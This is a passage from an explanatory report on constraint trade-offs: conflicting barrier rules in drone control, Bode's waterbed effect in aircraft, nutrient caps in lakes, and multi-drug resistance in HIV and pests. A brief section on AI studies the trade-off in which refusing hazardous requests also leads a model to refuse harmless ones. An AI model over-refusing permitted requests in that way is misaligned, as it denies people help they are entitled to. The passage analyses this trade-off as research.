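Because the requirement is negative, the drone may still accelerate away. As in the corner, the drone can do more for one rule alone than for both together, because swerving towards one station turns it away from the other. When Yang and He shifted the faster drone's starting position slightly to either side, the margins of the single rules lay between 0.148 and 0.343, so the drone would have passed every test of one rule at a time. The joint margin had been 12.03 half a second earlier, so the current margin gives little warning.

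The same calculation shows which rules cause a conflict. Yang and He prove that the joint margin also equals the smallest value of

$$2\,\Big\|\sum_i \mu_i c_i\Big\|_1 - \sum_i \mu_i \beta_i$$

over all sets of non-negative weights $\mu_i$ that add up to 1. The first term is the most that the drone's motors can deliver in the weighted direction, and the second is what the rules require there. The weights are a kind of Lagrange multiplier, measuring lost room instead of lost reward. At 20.45 m/s they are about 0.5 each, so both rules contribute equally.

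With Yang and He's settings, moving one station's range limit in by a metre raises that rule's requirement by 1 m/s². The rule's weight is about 0.5, so the joint margin falls by about 0.5. Suppose the drone were flying slightly slower, so that the joint margin was 0.30 and each rule's own margin was about 0.73. Tightening one limit by 70 centimetres for extra safety would reduce that rule's own margin to about 0.03, so the drone could still satisfy that rule on its own. But the joint margin would fall to −0.05, leaving the drone with no permitted action. Tightening a rule whose weight is zero does not reduce the joint margin at first.

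A positive joint margin means only that a permitted action exists at that moment. The drone starts with a margin well above zero, but it would leave the permitted area whatever it did, because braking at 2 m/s² from 20.45 m/s takes about 105 metres and the edge is only 51 metres away. The example shows two rules conflicting at one moment, but these rules would not have kept the drone in range. Breeden and Panagou's rules are stronger in this respect, since each protects its own wall indefinitely.

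Yang and He also built a controller that uses the margin. At each step, it considers nine actions, ranging from the one the ordinary filter would choose to the one with the largest margin. For each action, it predicts the joint margin half a second ahead. It then picks the action closest to the filter's choice that keeps the predicted margin above a threshold. If no action does, it picks the one with the largest predicted margin.

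They tested it in simulation with four drones that had to form a communication chain from two fixed stations to a ship. The drones had to stay within 850 metres of their assigned partners and at least 10 metres apart. Yang and He ran the ordinary filter and the new controller from the same 20 starting conditions at each of two distances:

| Distance to the ship | Ordinary filter | Margin-based controller |
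|---|---|---|
| 1,097 metres | completed 20 of 20 | completed 20 of 20, without intervening |
| 1,219 metres | completed 0 of 20 | completed 20 of 20 |

At the longer distance, the ordinary filter ran out of permitted actions after about 32 seconds in every run. The critical link was then between 825 and 832 metres long, still within the range limit. The destination was also within the rules, since the longest link there would have been 840 metres. But on the way, the drones were moving too fast to satisfy all the rules at once. The new controller began to change the drones' commands one to two seconds before the ordinary filter failed.

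The 20 runs are close to a single experiment, because the starting positions differed by at most 2 metres along each axis and the starting speeds by at most 0.2 m/s. Yang and He did not vary the threshold or add disturbances such as wind. The runs are good evidence that the conflict is real and avoidable in this task, but they provide little evidence about how often it occurs in other tasks.

### When rules are provably compatible

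If the brakes were unlimited, the corner would cause no conflict, because the vehicle could brake at the deceleration of 2 that the walls jointly require. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. If a system has as many controls as quantities to limit, and the controls have no maximum and can steer each quantity independently, then upper and lower limits on every quantity are always compatible.

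Real controls have a maximum, and several rules may depend on the same control. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives exact conditions for rules to be compatible in linear systems, covering both complications. Rules that act through the same combination of controls form a group. Within a group, each rule sets either a lower or an upper bound on a single number, and the limits of the actuators (the motors or control surfaces) add further bounds. A group is compatible if its highest lower bound does not exceed its lowest upper bound. If the actuators can serve each group independently, the whole set of rules is compatible whenever every group is.

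In one example from Mousavi and colleagues, a vehicle moves along a line under five rules, with a maximum acceleration of 2. In one state that the original design permits, a rule requires an impossible acceleration of at least 2.6. The redesign makes two other rules, both limits on position, take effect earlier, so the vehicle slows down sooner and never reaches that state. They prove that, with suitable settings for the remaining parameters, the filter always has a permitted action.

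Tuning $\alpha$ cannot resolve every conflict between rules. A larger $\alpha$ in a barrier condition lets the system use up its slack $h$ faster, which can make the condition easier to satisfy while some slack remains. When $h$ is zero, changing $\alpha$ has no effect because $\alpha h$ stays zero. If rules conflict in a state where none has slack, as in the corner, the engineer has to redesign them.

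Their aircraft simulation had three limits, on roll rate, sideslip and sideways force, but only two controls, the ailerons and the rudder. Sideslip and sideways force depend on the rudder in the same way. A filter that enforced only the limits on roll rate and sideslip let the sideways force reach 0.00975 g, about 22% above its limit of 0.008 g. A filter that enforced all three limits kept all three within bounds using the same two controls, so the third limit was compatible with the others but had to be enforced too. This result alone is not evidence of displacement.

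Breeden and Panagou offer a method for both linear and nonlinear systems. The designer writes each rule separately but assumes weaker brakes than the vehicle has, which keeps some braking in reserve for the other rules. They prove that the rules are then compatible if no two of them push the vehicle in opposing directions. This covers corners of 90 degrees or more. In the right-angled corner, their version of the rules makes the vehicle stop within about $0.60s^2$, slightly more than the $0.50s^2$ it needs, so the vehicle must go somewhat slower to get the guarantee.

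In a sharper corner, braking for one wall works partly against braking for the other. With $\gamma = 1.25$, an angle of about 77 degrees, the cautious rules let the vehicle come within $0.48s^2$ of the corner, which is slightly too close. Breeden and Panagou solve this by adding a third wall, a vertical line through the corner that requires $q_1 \le 0$. This wall excludes no further positions, because the existing walls already keep the vehicle to the left of the line. But its barrier condition makes the vehicle slow down earlier, at $0.60s^2$, which makes all three rules compatible.

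Adding a constraint never gives a system more allowed actions at a given moment, but it can keep the system out of states where no action satisfies every rule. Breeden and Panagou used this idea in an algorithm that searches for states where the rules conflict and adds rules to exclude them, repeating until no conflicts remain or no permitted states are left. When they applied it to a spacecraft-like body that had to turn without pointing a sensitive instrument in either of two forbidden directions, two extra rules removed all the conflicts.

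Where no theorem applies, a computer can check the rules in advance. Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, calculate the equivalent of the joint margin at points on a grid. A positive margin at one point guarantees compatibility in a region around it, and the size of that region depends on how quickly the system's equations change. The algorithm refines the grid until these regions cover all the safe states or it finds a conflict. It always finishes if the rules are compatible with some room to spare, but the number of points rises steeply with the number of variables that describe the system. If redesign cannot remove a conflict, the engineer can slow the system down, strengthen its controls or rank the rules so that a less important one gives way.

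All these guarantees require equations that predict what each action will do, and nobody has such equations for a language-model agent in an open-ended software environment. A developer can still test several rules together in demanding situations, or require an agent to check that it can finish a task within the rules before taking an irreversible step, but neither is a proof.

### The waterbed effect

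Barrier rules conflict only in some states, and slowing a machine down often removes the conflict. Control theory also shows that in a certain class of feedback systems, reducing disturbances at some frequencies always amplifies them at others, a result much closer to displacement.

An autopilot measures an aircraft's motion and corrects it. The autopilot's sensitivity $|S(j\omega)|$ is the factor by which its feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency $\omega$. The autopilot halves the disturbance when the value is 0.5 and doubles it when the value is 2. It can amplify a fast disturbance because its corrections take time to act. By the time a correction takes effect, the disturbance may have reversed, so the correction reinforces it.

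In the 1940s, the engineer Hendrik Bode showed that for a system that is stable without feedback,

$$\int_0^\infty \ln |S(j\omega)|\, d\omega = 0.$$

Frequencies at which feedback reduces disturbances contribute negative amounts to the total, so other frequencies must contribute an equal positive amount. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise elsewhere.

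Suppose an autopilot halves every disturbance below 10 radians per second (rad/s). This contributes $10 \ln 0.5$, or about −6.9, to a fixed total, so disturbances at other frequencies must be amplified. If all the amplification falls between 10 and 20 rad/s, disturbances there double. If it is spread evenly from 10 to 80 rad/s, they grow by only 10%. A wider range of usable frequencies, or bandwidth, therefore lowers the peak. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) points out that spreading the amplification very thinly would require more bandwidth than is usually practical.

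In an unstable system, a small error left alone grows like $e^{pt}$, and the integral equals $\pi p$, which is greater than zero. If the system has several unstable modes, $p$ in the integral is the sum of their growth rates. Feedback therefore has to amplify disturbances more than it reduces them, as measured by this integral.

### The X-29 and the X-59

The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, was so unstable in pitch that it could fly only under computer control. At its most difficult design point, $p$ was about 6 per second, so an uncorrected error would double in about an eighth of a second. Its designers struggled to meet the military's standard robustness requirements. The control engineer Gunter Stein later recalled that the teams argued for years about what the others were doing wrong, even though a short calculation with Bode's integral would have shown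 that the aircraft was barely controllable to those standards.

Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (2025), a NASA paper, re-examines that calculation. Stein simplified the sensitivity curve to three parts. It rises in proportion to frequency up to $\Omega_1$, the highest frequency at which the aircraft performs well. It then stays at its peak $M_s$ up to $\Omega_a$, the highest frequency at which the controls work as intended, and equals 1 beyond that. Bode's integral becomes

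$$\Omega_1(\ln M_s - 1) + (\Omega_a - \Omega_1)\ln M_s = \pi p,$$

which gives

$$M_s = \exp\!\left[\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right].$$

For the X-29, Stein used $p = 6$, $\Omega_1 = 3$ and $\Omega_a = 40$, so the peak is about 1.73. Demanding good performance up to 10 rad/s instead of 3 raises it to about 2.06. The formula also shows how much the bandwidth matters:

| Available bandwidth $\Omega_a$ | Peak with $\Omega_1 = 3$ | Peak with $\Omega_1 = 10$ |
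|---|---|---|
| 25 rad/s | 2.40 | 3.17 |
| 40 rad/s | 1.73 | 2.06 |
| 80 rad/s | 1.31 | 1.43 |

A high peak also means the aircraft is closer to losing stability if its behaviour differs from the designers' model. A peak of about 2.00 or less guarantees the standard tolerance for errors in the strength of the controls, and a peak of about 1.31 or less guarantees the standard tolerance for errors in their timing. The X-29's peak of 1.73 therefore guarantees only the tolerance for errors in strength. A peak of 2.06 would guarantee neither, though the actual tolerances can be better than the guaranteed ones.

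Grauer found that Stein's bandwidth figure of 40 rad/s was right, but that the main limit was an actuator that responded well only up to about 20 rad/s, combined with the design of the control law. Stein had attributed the figure mainly to flexing of the airframe, and also to the speed of the flight computer. Grauer found that the airframe began to flex only at about 70 rad/s and that the computer was fast enough.

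Grauer demonstrated this with a detailed model of the X-29 in a less unstable flight condition. The basic control loop had an effective bandwidth of about 25 rad/s. Adding the sensor and the filters needed in practice cut this to 16 rad/s and raised the peak. The designers had also added lead compensation, which makes the controller anticipate changes in the aircraft's motion. This extended the bandwidth to about 40 rad/s and lowered the peak. The integral was 9.587 in all three versions, as Bode's formula predicts, so better design could spread out the total but not reduce it.

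The X-59, which NASA and Lockheed Martin are developing to fly faster than sound with a quieter boom, is only about half as unstable as the X-29. But its airframe starts to flex at about 33 rad/s, which leaves its controller less bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 25 rad/s, Stein's formula gave lower peaks than Grauer found in detailed models of the aircraft. Even so, the tolerances were adequate when Grauer checked them directly in those models. Grauer concludes that the formula explains why such aircraft are hard to control but is too imprecise for designing them.

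### Where the law stops

Bode's law holds for linear feedback systems whose properties do not change over time and whose feedback weakens quickly enough at high frequencies (formally, the loop needs at least two more poles than zeros). Emami-Naeini and de Roover give a linear example that does not meet this last condition. Its integral is $-\pi/2$ rather than zero, which means that feedback reduces disturbances more than it amplifies them.

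Nonlinear controllers can escape some of the trade-off. In *Beyond the Waterbed Effect* (2018), Chen, Saikumar and colleagues added a nonlinear reset mechanism to a linear controller for a positioning stage accurate to nanometres. The stage followed commands more accurately and suppressed noise better, with a similar tolerance for timing errors. But nonlinearity does not remove every limit of this kind. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) uses information theory to generalize Bode's formula to some nonlinear systems, and recovers the original formula in the linear case.

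Nobody has found a comparable conservation law for AI safety training. Bode's proof relies on linear equations with fixed coefficients, which don't describe training or a language model's behaviour. If a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests more often, no known theorem implies that another kind of harm must increase by a matching amount.

The closest analogue concerns refusals. Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, define reliability $R$ as the probability that a model answers a harmless request, and safety $S$ as the probability that it refuses a hazardous one. Their model gives

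$$\ln\frac{R}{1-R} + \ln\frac{S}{1-S} = K,$$

where $K$ measures how well the AI model's responses distinguish the two kinds of request. If a model answers 90% of harmless requests and refuses 90% of hazardous ones, $K$ is about 4.4. Raising refusals of hazardous requests to 99% at the same $K$ would cut answers to harmless ones to about 45%.

Some value of $K$ fits any pair of rates strictly between 0 and 1, so the equation is informative only if $K$ stays constant while something else changes. Yi and colleagues compared it with data from two earlier experiments that varied a model's threshold for refusing. The results lay close to curves of constant $K$, which supports the trade-off for changes of threshold. But $K$ is not fixed, because training can also improve a model's ability to tell the requests apart. With $K$ at about 9.2, the model could reach 99% on both measures.

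*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves a stricter trade-off for a particular situation. An AI gives public advice to a defender and an attacker whose interests are directly opposed. Neither can always work out their best strategy alone, and the attacker has at least as much computing ability as the defender. In almost all games of this type, knowing the defender's best strategy makes the attacker's easy to calculate. An AI that always gives the defender enough help therefore always gives the attacker enough too.

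The theorem assumes that both players receive the same advice and can interpret it. If the AI can tell them apart and advise the defender privately, it can help the defender without helping the attacker. Mattsson and colleagues also study games in which the AI has information that the players lack, instead of greater computing power. In some of these games, publicly revealing part of the information gives the defender the greatest possible benefit without helping the attacker, but revealing all of it does not.

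## What do ecology and the evolution of resistance show about controlling one pressure at a time?

Ecologists seldom have the equations that let a control engineer calculate where two rules will conflict. They learn from experiments and from what happens when a government limits one pollutant but not another. Doctors and farmers have learned from viruses and insects, which evolve resistance to whatever is killing them.

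### When reducing one stressor helps

A stressor is an environmental condition that harms living things when it leaves its normal range. Local managers can reduce some stressors, such as polluted water, but not global ones such as warming. In *Managing for Interactions between Local and Global Stressors of Ecosystems*, Brown, Saunders and colleagues (2013) asked when reducing a local stressor makes up for a global one.

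The benefit of controlling one of two pressures depends on how they combine. Suppose warming and pollution would each kill 10% of a seagrass bed per year on their own.

- If the effects are additive, the two together kill 20%, and cleaning the water saves 10 percentage points.
- If they are synergistic, the two together kill more than the sum, say 30%. Cleaning the water then saves 20 points.
- If they are antagonistic, the two together kill less than the sum. At 12%, cleaning the water saves only 2 points. At 8%, pollution is protecting the plants from heat, and cleaning the water raises deaths to 10%.

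Brown and colleagues call the last case a mitigative antagonism. Sediment can have this effect on corals because cloudy water shades them from light that adds to heat stress.

They put these cases into a model of Mediterranean seagrass in which the yearly death rate is

$$M = a_1 W + a_2 L + a_3 WL + K.$$

Here $W$ is the temperature, and $L$ is 1 if the water is polluted and 0 if it is clean. Cleaning the water therefore lowers the death rate by $a_2 + a_3 W$. The bed counts as lost when its density falls to 10%, because it is unlikely to recover after that. The four cases below use $a_2 = 0.02$ and a temperature of about 26°C, which their settings imply.

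| Interaction | $a_3$ | Change in yearly death rate from cleaning the water | Bed lost if polluted | Bed lost if clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | 0.001 | −4.6 points | 2049 | 2087 |
| Additive | 0 | −2.0 points | 2049 | 2062 |
| Antagonistic, weaker | −0.0005 | −0.7 points | 2049 | 2053 |
| Antagonistic, mitigative | −0.001 | +0.6 points | 2050 | 2046 |

The same clean-up gains 38 years in one case and loses four in another, although the interaction is at most about 5% as large as the effect of one degree of warming. Brown and colleagues set $K$ so that the 2010 death rate was the same in every case. A manager who only watched the polluted bed decline could not tell which case applied.

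The table also shows that an interaction between two stressors can strengthen the case for fixing one at a time. When the stressors are synergistic, a single fix is more valuable because removing either one also removes the extra harm they do together. A single fix achieves less than expected when the stressors are antagonistic.

Two stressors can be antagonistic because they harm the same species. In a second model, warming and fishing would each eliminate half the fish species on a reef on its own. If a species' sensitivity to warming is unrelated to its sensitivity to fishing, warming removes 50% of the original species and fishing removes a further 25%. If the same species are sensitive to both, fishing removes few more, so a fishing ban saves few.

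These are illustrations rather than forecasts. Nobody knew which case applied to seagrass, and Brown and colleagues knew of no demonstrated mitigative antagonism there. They cite surveys of experiments in which about a third of interactions were synergies and about a third were antagonisms, but they expect acting under an antagonism to usually waste effort rather than do damage.

Some single fixes work. In *Management of Local Stressors Can Improve the Resilience of Marine Canopy Algae*, Strain, van Belzen and colleagues (2015) tested a large brown seaweed from the Adriatic. Reducing sediment raised the survival of newly settled seaweed by about 90% where waves were strong. Reducing nutrients raised the survival of young plants by about 20% in water heated to 27°C, a temperature projected for 2100.

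### An interaction that changes sign

Two stressors can combine differently at different intensities. In *Tipping point arises earlier under a multiple-stressor scenario*, Carrier-Belleau, Pascal and colleagues (2023) kept zebra mussels in 130 small aquaria for two months. They used 13 levels of fertilizer and gave half the aquaria a weekly dose of salt water.

Without salt water, deaths began to climb at 70 grams of fertilizer. With salt water, deaths rose until about 27 grams, fell until about 84 grams, and then rose again. At low fertilizer levels, the two stressors were additive or synergistic. From 70 grams upward they were antagonistic, and at 70 and 90 grams the fertilizer reversed the harm from the salt, possibly because it fed the algae that mussels eat.

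A regulator who tested fertilizer alone might have set a limit of 60 grams, which is well past the first turning point for mussels that also face salt water. In the salted aquaria, cutting fertilizer from 84 grams to 27 would have increased deaths, and only a larger cut would have reduced them. This inference needs some care because the experiment kept each aquarium at one fertilizer level and never tested a reduction. It also covered only one species, and all the deaths came in the final week.

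### Liebig's law and the lake that made its own nitrogen

Eutrophication occurs when nutrients from sewage and farms, mainly nitrogen and phosphorus, feed dense blooms of algae. When the algae decay, they use up the oxygen in deep water, which can kill fish. Governments have argued for decades over whether to cut one nutrient or both.

Liebig's law of the minimum, named after the nineteenth-century chemist Justus von Liebig, holds that growth depends on whichever nutrient is scarcest relative to need. Algae contain about seven parts of nitrogen to one of phosphorus by weight. If a lake has $N$ kilograms of available nitrogen and $P$ of phosphorus, the amount of algae it can support is

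$$B = \min\left(\frac{N}{7},\; P\right),$$

measured by the phosphorus the algae contain. With 70 kilograms of nitrogen and 20 of phosphorus, $B$ is 10. Cutting phosphorus to 12 changes nothing, while halving nitrogen halves the algae. The nutrients are complements, so one cap is enough if it makes its nutrient the scarce one.

Cutting nitrogen may not limit the algae for long, even though it is the right choice on these figures. Some cyanobacteria (blue-green algae) can fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas from the air into a form living things can use. If they make up the shortage, the lake eventually supports 20 units of algae however little nitrogen flows in. The air has no comparable supply of phosphorus.

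In *Eutrophication of lakes cannot be controlled by reducing nitrogen input* (2008), Schindler, Hecky and colleagues tested this on Lake 227, a five-hectare lake in Ontario. They fertilized it for 37 years, keeping phosphorus at roughly 20 to 30 kilograms a year. They began with about 300 kilograms of nitrogen a year, cut it to 110 in 1975 and stopped adding it in 1990.

Nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria were undetectable before 1975. They appeared in large numbers within weeks of the first cut in nitrogen, and after 1990 they made up at least half of the algae in every year but one. Restricting nitrogen changed which species bloomed, but the average mass of algae did not differ significantly between the three periods.

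The exception was 1996. The researchers had added pike, which ate all the minnows, and without minnows the water fleas that graze on algae multiplied. The mass of algae fell to about a sixth of its long-term average, even though as much phosphorus was going in as before. The effect lasted only a year, but it shows that something other than the nutrient supply could limit the algae.

Lake 227 is only one lake, but it is strong evidence that cutting nitrogen alone can fail. It doesn't show that cutting phosphorus alone works, because nobody cut the phosphorus. For that, Schindler and colleagues relied partly on nearby Lake 226, which they divided with a curtain. They added carbon and nitrogen to both sides and phosphorus to one, and large blooms grew on the side with phosphorus. *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* (Schindler, 2012) also lists about twenty waters that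 recovered after phosphorus controls, including Lake Geneva and Lake Ontario.

Schindler also explains why short tests mislead. A researcher who added nutrients to bottles of water taken from Lake 227 in midsummer would find that nitrogen made the algae grow, and might recommend cutting nitrogen, even though nobody was adding nitrogen to the lake. Ecologists call the nutrient that limits growth over days or weeks the proximate limit, and the one that limits it over years the ultimate limit. Restricting the short-term limiting nutrient controls growth only until more of it arrives from another source.

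### What flows downstream

In *Controlling Eutrophication* (2009), Conley, Paerl and colleagues accept that phosphorus controls improved many lakes, but they object that the water flows on to the sea.

Suppose a river brings 70 tonnes of nitrogen and 10 of phosphorus into a lake each year. The algae use all of both, then sink and take the nutrients with them. If a government halves the phosphorus, the lake grows half as much algae, and 35 tonnes of unused nitrogen flow on to an estuary. If the estuary has plenty of phosphorus and is short of nitrogen, it will grow exactly as much extra algae as the lake has lost. Halving both nutrients would halve the algae in the lake and leave no nitrogen to pass on. (In reality, bacteria return some of the nitrogen to the air on the way, so the transfer would be smaller.)

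Conley and colleagues describe several such cases. On the Neuse River in North Carolina, better sewage treatment and a ban on phosphate detergents stopped the blooms in the freshwater stretch, but eutrophication and oxygen loss worsened further down the estuary. Early phosphorus cuts on the Rhine and other rivers sent more nitrogen into the North Sea, with effects as far away as the Norwegian coast. Modelling of the Gulf of Mexico suggests that cutting only phosphorus in the Mississippi could enlarge the Gulf's oxygen-starved "dead zone" and move it westward. *Double trouble for water life* (2009), a news release about Paerl's research on estuaries, warns that treating one stretch of water may at worst "aggravate downstream ecological conditions".

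A phosphorus cap fails to protect estuaries partly because salt water affects the supply of both nutrients in Liebig's formula. Sulfate in seawater causes the bottom mud to release phosphorus, so a cap on river inputs controls less of the supply. Sulfate also hinders cyanobacteria from taking up molybdenum, a metal they need to fix nitrogen, so they grow slowly and grazing animals keep their numbers low. Conley and colleagues report that significant fixation by floating cyanobacteria is rare in coastal waters once salinity passes 8 to 10 (the open ocean is about 35). These waters therefore mostly lack the supply of nitrogen from the air that made the nitrogen cut fail in Lake 227, so a nitrogen cap can work.

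They also doubt that cutting phosphorus alone will work in some lakes, such as Taihu in China and Okeechobee in Florida, where phosphorus cycles rapidly between mud and water. In a letter to the same journal, Schindler's side replied that the release of phosphorus from the mud fades over years or decades once the inflow stops. They added that no whole-ecosystem study had shown that cutting nitrogen reduces eutrophication, and that other researchers had measured considerable nitrogen fixation on the beds of shallow, salty estuaries.

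Money is one reason the argument has lasted. Schindler cites an estimate that meeting European targets for the Baltic Sea would cost 3.1 billion euros if countries control both nutrients, but only 0.21 to 0.43 billion if they control phosphorus alone. An unnecessary second constraint would therefore be very expensive.

### Where the dispute stands

The two sides still disagreed in 2016, when they published opposing reviews. Schindler (2016) found that long-term studies of lakes supported controlling phosphorus alone, while Paerl (2016) called that view overgeneralized. Support for controlling both phosphorus and nitrogen has grown since then, but none of the newer evidence is conclusive for lakes.

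Shatwell and Köhler responded to Schindler's demand for whole-lake evidence with a 37-year record of Müggelsee, a shallow lake in Berlin. They found that summer cyanobacteria declined as nitrogen inputs fell, and that nitrogen-fixing species did not take over. Phosphorus inputs also fell, so the effect of nitrogen is harder to isolate than in Lake 227, but Schindler's side had said that no such case existed.

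In a replicated experiment, Andersen, Taylor and colleagues (2025, *Nitrogen fixation may not alleviate stoichiometric imbalances that limit primary production*) enclosed twelve columns of pond water, each three metres wide and open to the air and the mud. They gave every column the same amount of phosphorus and one of four amounts of nitrogen. In the columns given the least nitrogen, fixation supplied between half and three-quarters of the nitrogen in the algae, yet these columns had no more algae than unfertilized ponds. Nitrogen also did not build up over the three years, as it should have if fixation were going to make up the shortage.

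Schindler had already objected that experiments in enclosures of this kind were too small and too brief, and three years is short compared with the Lake 227 experiment. Andersen and colleagues also estimated algae from chlorophyll, the green pigment, and the Lake 227 experiment showed that algae short of nitrogen contain less chlorophyll for their weight. Part of the difference between the treatments could therefore come from paler algae rather than fewer algae.

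Surveys of many lakes give broader but weaker evidence. Smart Water Magazine reports a statistical study which found that 60% of the lakes examined were very probably limited by both nitrogen and phosphorus. Zhou, Peñuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Preferential nitrogen retention characterizes current eutrophication in United States lakes*, note that the share of American lakes with low chlorophyll fell from 46% in 2012 to 31% in 2022, despite decades of phosphorus control. In their model of 121 lakes, most retained phosphorus more strongly than nitrogen in 2012, but by 2022, 93% retained nitrogen more strongly. They attribute the change mainly to nutrients already circulating in the lakes. Inputs from outside hardly changed over the decade, so we cannot tell from the decline what a further cut in either nutrient would do.

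The amount of algae is also only a proxy for harm. Gobler (2026) reports in *The role of nitrogen and phosphorus limitation in controlling cellular saxitoxin quotas* that cyanobacteria grown with little phosphorus contained up to five times as much saxitoxin, a nerve poison, per cell. If a phosphorus cut halved the number of cells and each became five times as toxic, the water would hold two and a half times as much poison. The fivefold increase is a laboratory maximum, not a forecast for any lake. But a 2025 conference abstract, *Field observations show that microcystin concentration increases*, reports that another toxin, microcystin, increases in the field when phosphorus falls and nitrogen does not.

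On this evidence, capping one nutrient is enough where the cap covers the only supply of a nutrient the algae need, and where nobody downstream depends on the algae to use up the other nutrient. Many inland lakes may meet both conditions if managers wait long enough. Rivers that feed a nitrogen-limited coast do not meet the second condition, so the case for cutting both nutrients there is strong.

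### How many mutations does a virus need?

Unlike the changes in a lake, natural selection is a kind of search. A virus produces many slightly different copies, and those that survive a drug leave more descendants. Capability here can be measured as the size of the search, which is the number of copies multiplied by how often they mutate.

Perelson, Neumann and colleagues (1996), in *HIV-1 Dynamics in Vivo*, estimated that an untreated patient produces about $10^{10}$ new HIV particles a day. Mansky and Temin (1995), in *Lower In Vivo Mutation Rate of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Type 1*, measured about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ mutations per site in each round of copying. If resistance to a treatment requires $k$ particular mutations, and they arise independently, the expected number of new particles a day that carry all of them is

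$$10^{10} \times (3 \times 10^{-5})^k.$$

| Mutations required | At $10^{10}$ new particles a day | At $10^{12}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 30 million |
| 2 | 9 | 900 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

If one mutation is enough to defeat a drug, resistant virus will be present on the first day of treatment with that drug alone. If three drugs each require a different mutation, a fully resistant particle should appear about once in ten years. A virus population a hundred times larger would produce one about every five weeks. Each extra mutation required makes fully resistant particles about 33,000 times rarer, so the population would have to grow by that factor to cancel out one additional drug.

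The protection a drug combination gives depends on how many separate mutations the virus needs to resist it, rather than the number of drugs. If a single mutation gave resistance to all three, there would again be 300,000 resistant particles a day, and the second and third drugs would add nothing against them. This resembles a common-cause failure. Nevirapine and efavirenz, two HIV drugs that act on the same part of the same enzyme, are close to this case. One common mutation, K103N, defeats both, so two mutations would be enough to defeat a three-drug treatment that included them.

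The calculation is rough. Resistance could be rarer than the table implies, because most new particles never infect a cell and perhaps only one of the three possible mutations at a site gives resistance. It could also be more common, because viruses can exchange genetic material and mutants from earlier days may still be present.

Whether drugs are given together or in sequence matters as much as how many are given. Suppose a doctor gives one drug, waits for it to fail, and then adds the next. By the time the second drug arrives, nearly all the virus resists the first. If the population has recovered to its old size, about 300,000 new particles a day will also resist the second. The virus can easily evolve resistance to three drugs in turn this way, but evolving resistance to all three at once is nearly impossible. Patching exploits one at a time has the same weakness, if the optimizer keeps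 what it learned from getting past the earlier patches.

*Treatment with Indinavir, Zidovudine, and Lamivudine* (Gulick, Mellors and colleagues, 1997) reports a clinical trial that came close to testing this directly, in HIV patients who had all taken zidovudine before. After 24 weeks, the amount of virus was below 500 copies per millilitre in 28 of 31 patients on all three drugs, 12 of 28 on indinavir alone, and none of 30 on zidovudine and lamivudine. The doctors then gave every group all three drugs. In a follow-up published in 1998, 78% of those who had started with three drugs were still below that level at 100 weeks, compared with 30 to 45% of those who had reached three in stages. Since all the groups ended on the same drugs, the difference came from whether patients started them together or in stages.

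### Crops with one toxin or two

Farmers have run a similar experiment on insects with Bt crops, which carry genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that make the plants produce proteins toxic to certain pests. The first varieties produced one toxin against each pest, and many later ones, called pyramids, produce two or more.

The reasoning is the same as for HIV. If one insect in a thousand can survive each toxin, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, one in a million can survive both. But if farmers have already used the first toxin so heavily that half the insects resist it, one in two thousand will survive the pair. (This leaves out the details of inheritance, which usually requires two copies of a resistance gene.)

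Greenhouse experiments support both halves of the argument. In *Transgenic plants expressing two Bacillus thuringiensis toxins delay insect resistance evolution*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2003) raised diamondback moths on broccoli for 24 generations. Resistance to plants with two toxins evolved more slowly than resistance to single-toxin plants grown side by side. In 2005 they reported that when two-toxin plants grew alongside plants with only one of the toxins, both kinds failed to control the moths after 24 to 26 generations. Among moths exposed only to two-toxin plants, few or none could survive on either kind. The single-toxin plants had let the moths acquire one resistance at a time.

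The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, fits this pattern. Farmers in India began planting cotton that produces one toxin, Cry1Ac, in 2002, and cotton that produces both Cry1Ac and a second toxin, Cry2Ab, in 2006. Resistance to Cry1Ac was spreading while the two-toxin cotton came into use. Naik, Kumbhare and colleagues documented populations resistant to both toxins in *Field-evolved resistance of pink bollworm* (2018).

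Factors other than the number of toxins also affected how quickly resistance evolved. In Arizona, the same insect faced cotton with Cry1Ac alone from 1996, but *Delayed resistance to transgenic cotton in pink bollworm* (Tabashnik, Dennehy and Carrière, 2005) reports no net increase in resistance between 1997 and 2004. American rules required farmers to plant refuges, areas of ordinary cotton where susceptible insects survive. The rare resistant moths then mostly mate with susceptible ones, and their offspring die on Bt cotton. Few Indian farmers planted refuges. One toxin with refuges stayed effective longer than two toxins without them, although the countries also differed in other ways, such as climate and the length of the growing season.

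A pyramid is also weaker than it looks if resistance to one toxin brings resistance to another, which biologists call cross-resistance. *Field-evolved resistance by western corn rootworm to multiple Bacillus thuringiensis toxins* (Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues, 2014) reports that in Iowa maize fields, rootworms that had evolved resistance to the toxin Cry3Bb1 also resisted the closely related mCry3A, but not a third, quite different toxin. In those fields, switching from Cry3Bb1 to mCry3A gave little protection, and a pyramid of Cry3Bb1 and the third toxin was in effect a single-toxin crop.

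Cross-resistance can be hard to predict, and it can run in one direction. Selecting pink bollworms for resistance to the toxin Cry1Ac had produced little or no resistance to toxins like Cry2Ab. But *Asymmetrical cross-resistance between Bacillus thuringiensis toxins Cry1Ac and Cry2Ab in pink bollworm* (Tabashnik, Unnithan and colleagues, 2009) reports that insects selected on Cry2Ab became up to 240 times as resistant to it and up to 420 times as resistant to Cry1Ac. Scientists had thought cross-resistance unlikely because the two toxins bind to different sites in the insect gut. The cross-resistance was partial, and larvae that resisted both toxins in laboratory food still died on cotton that produced both.

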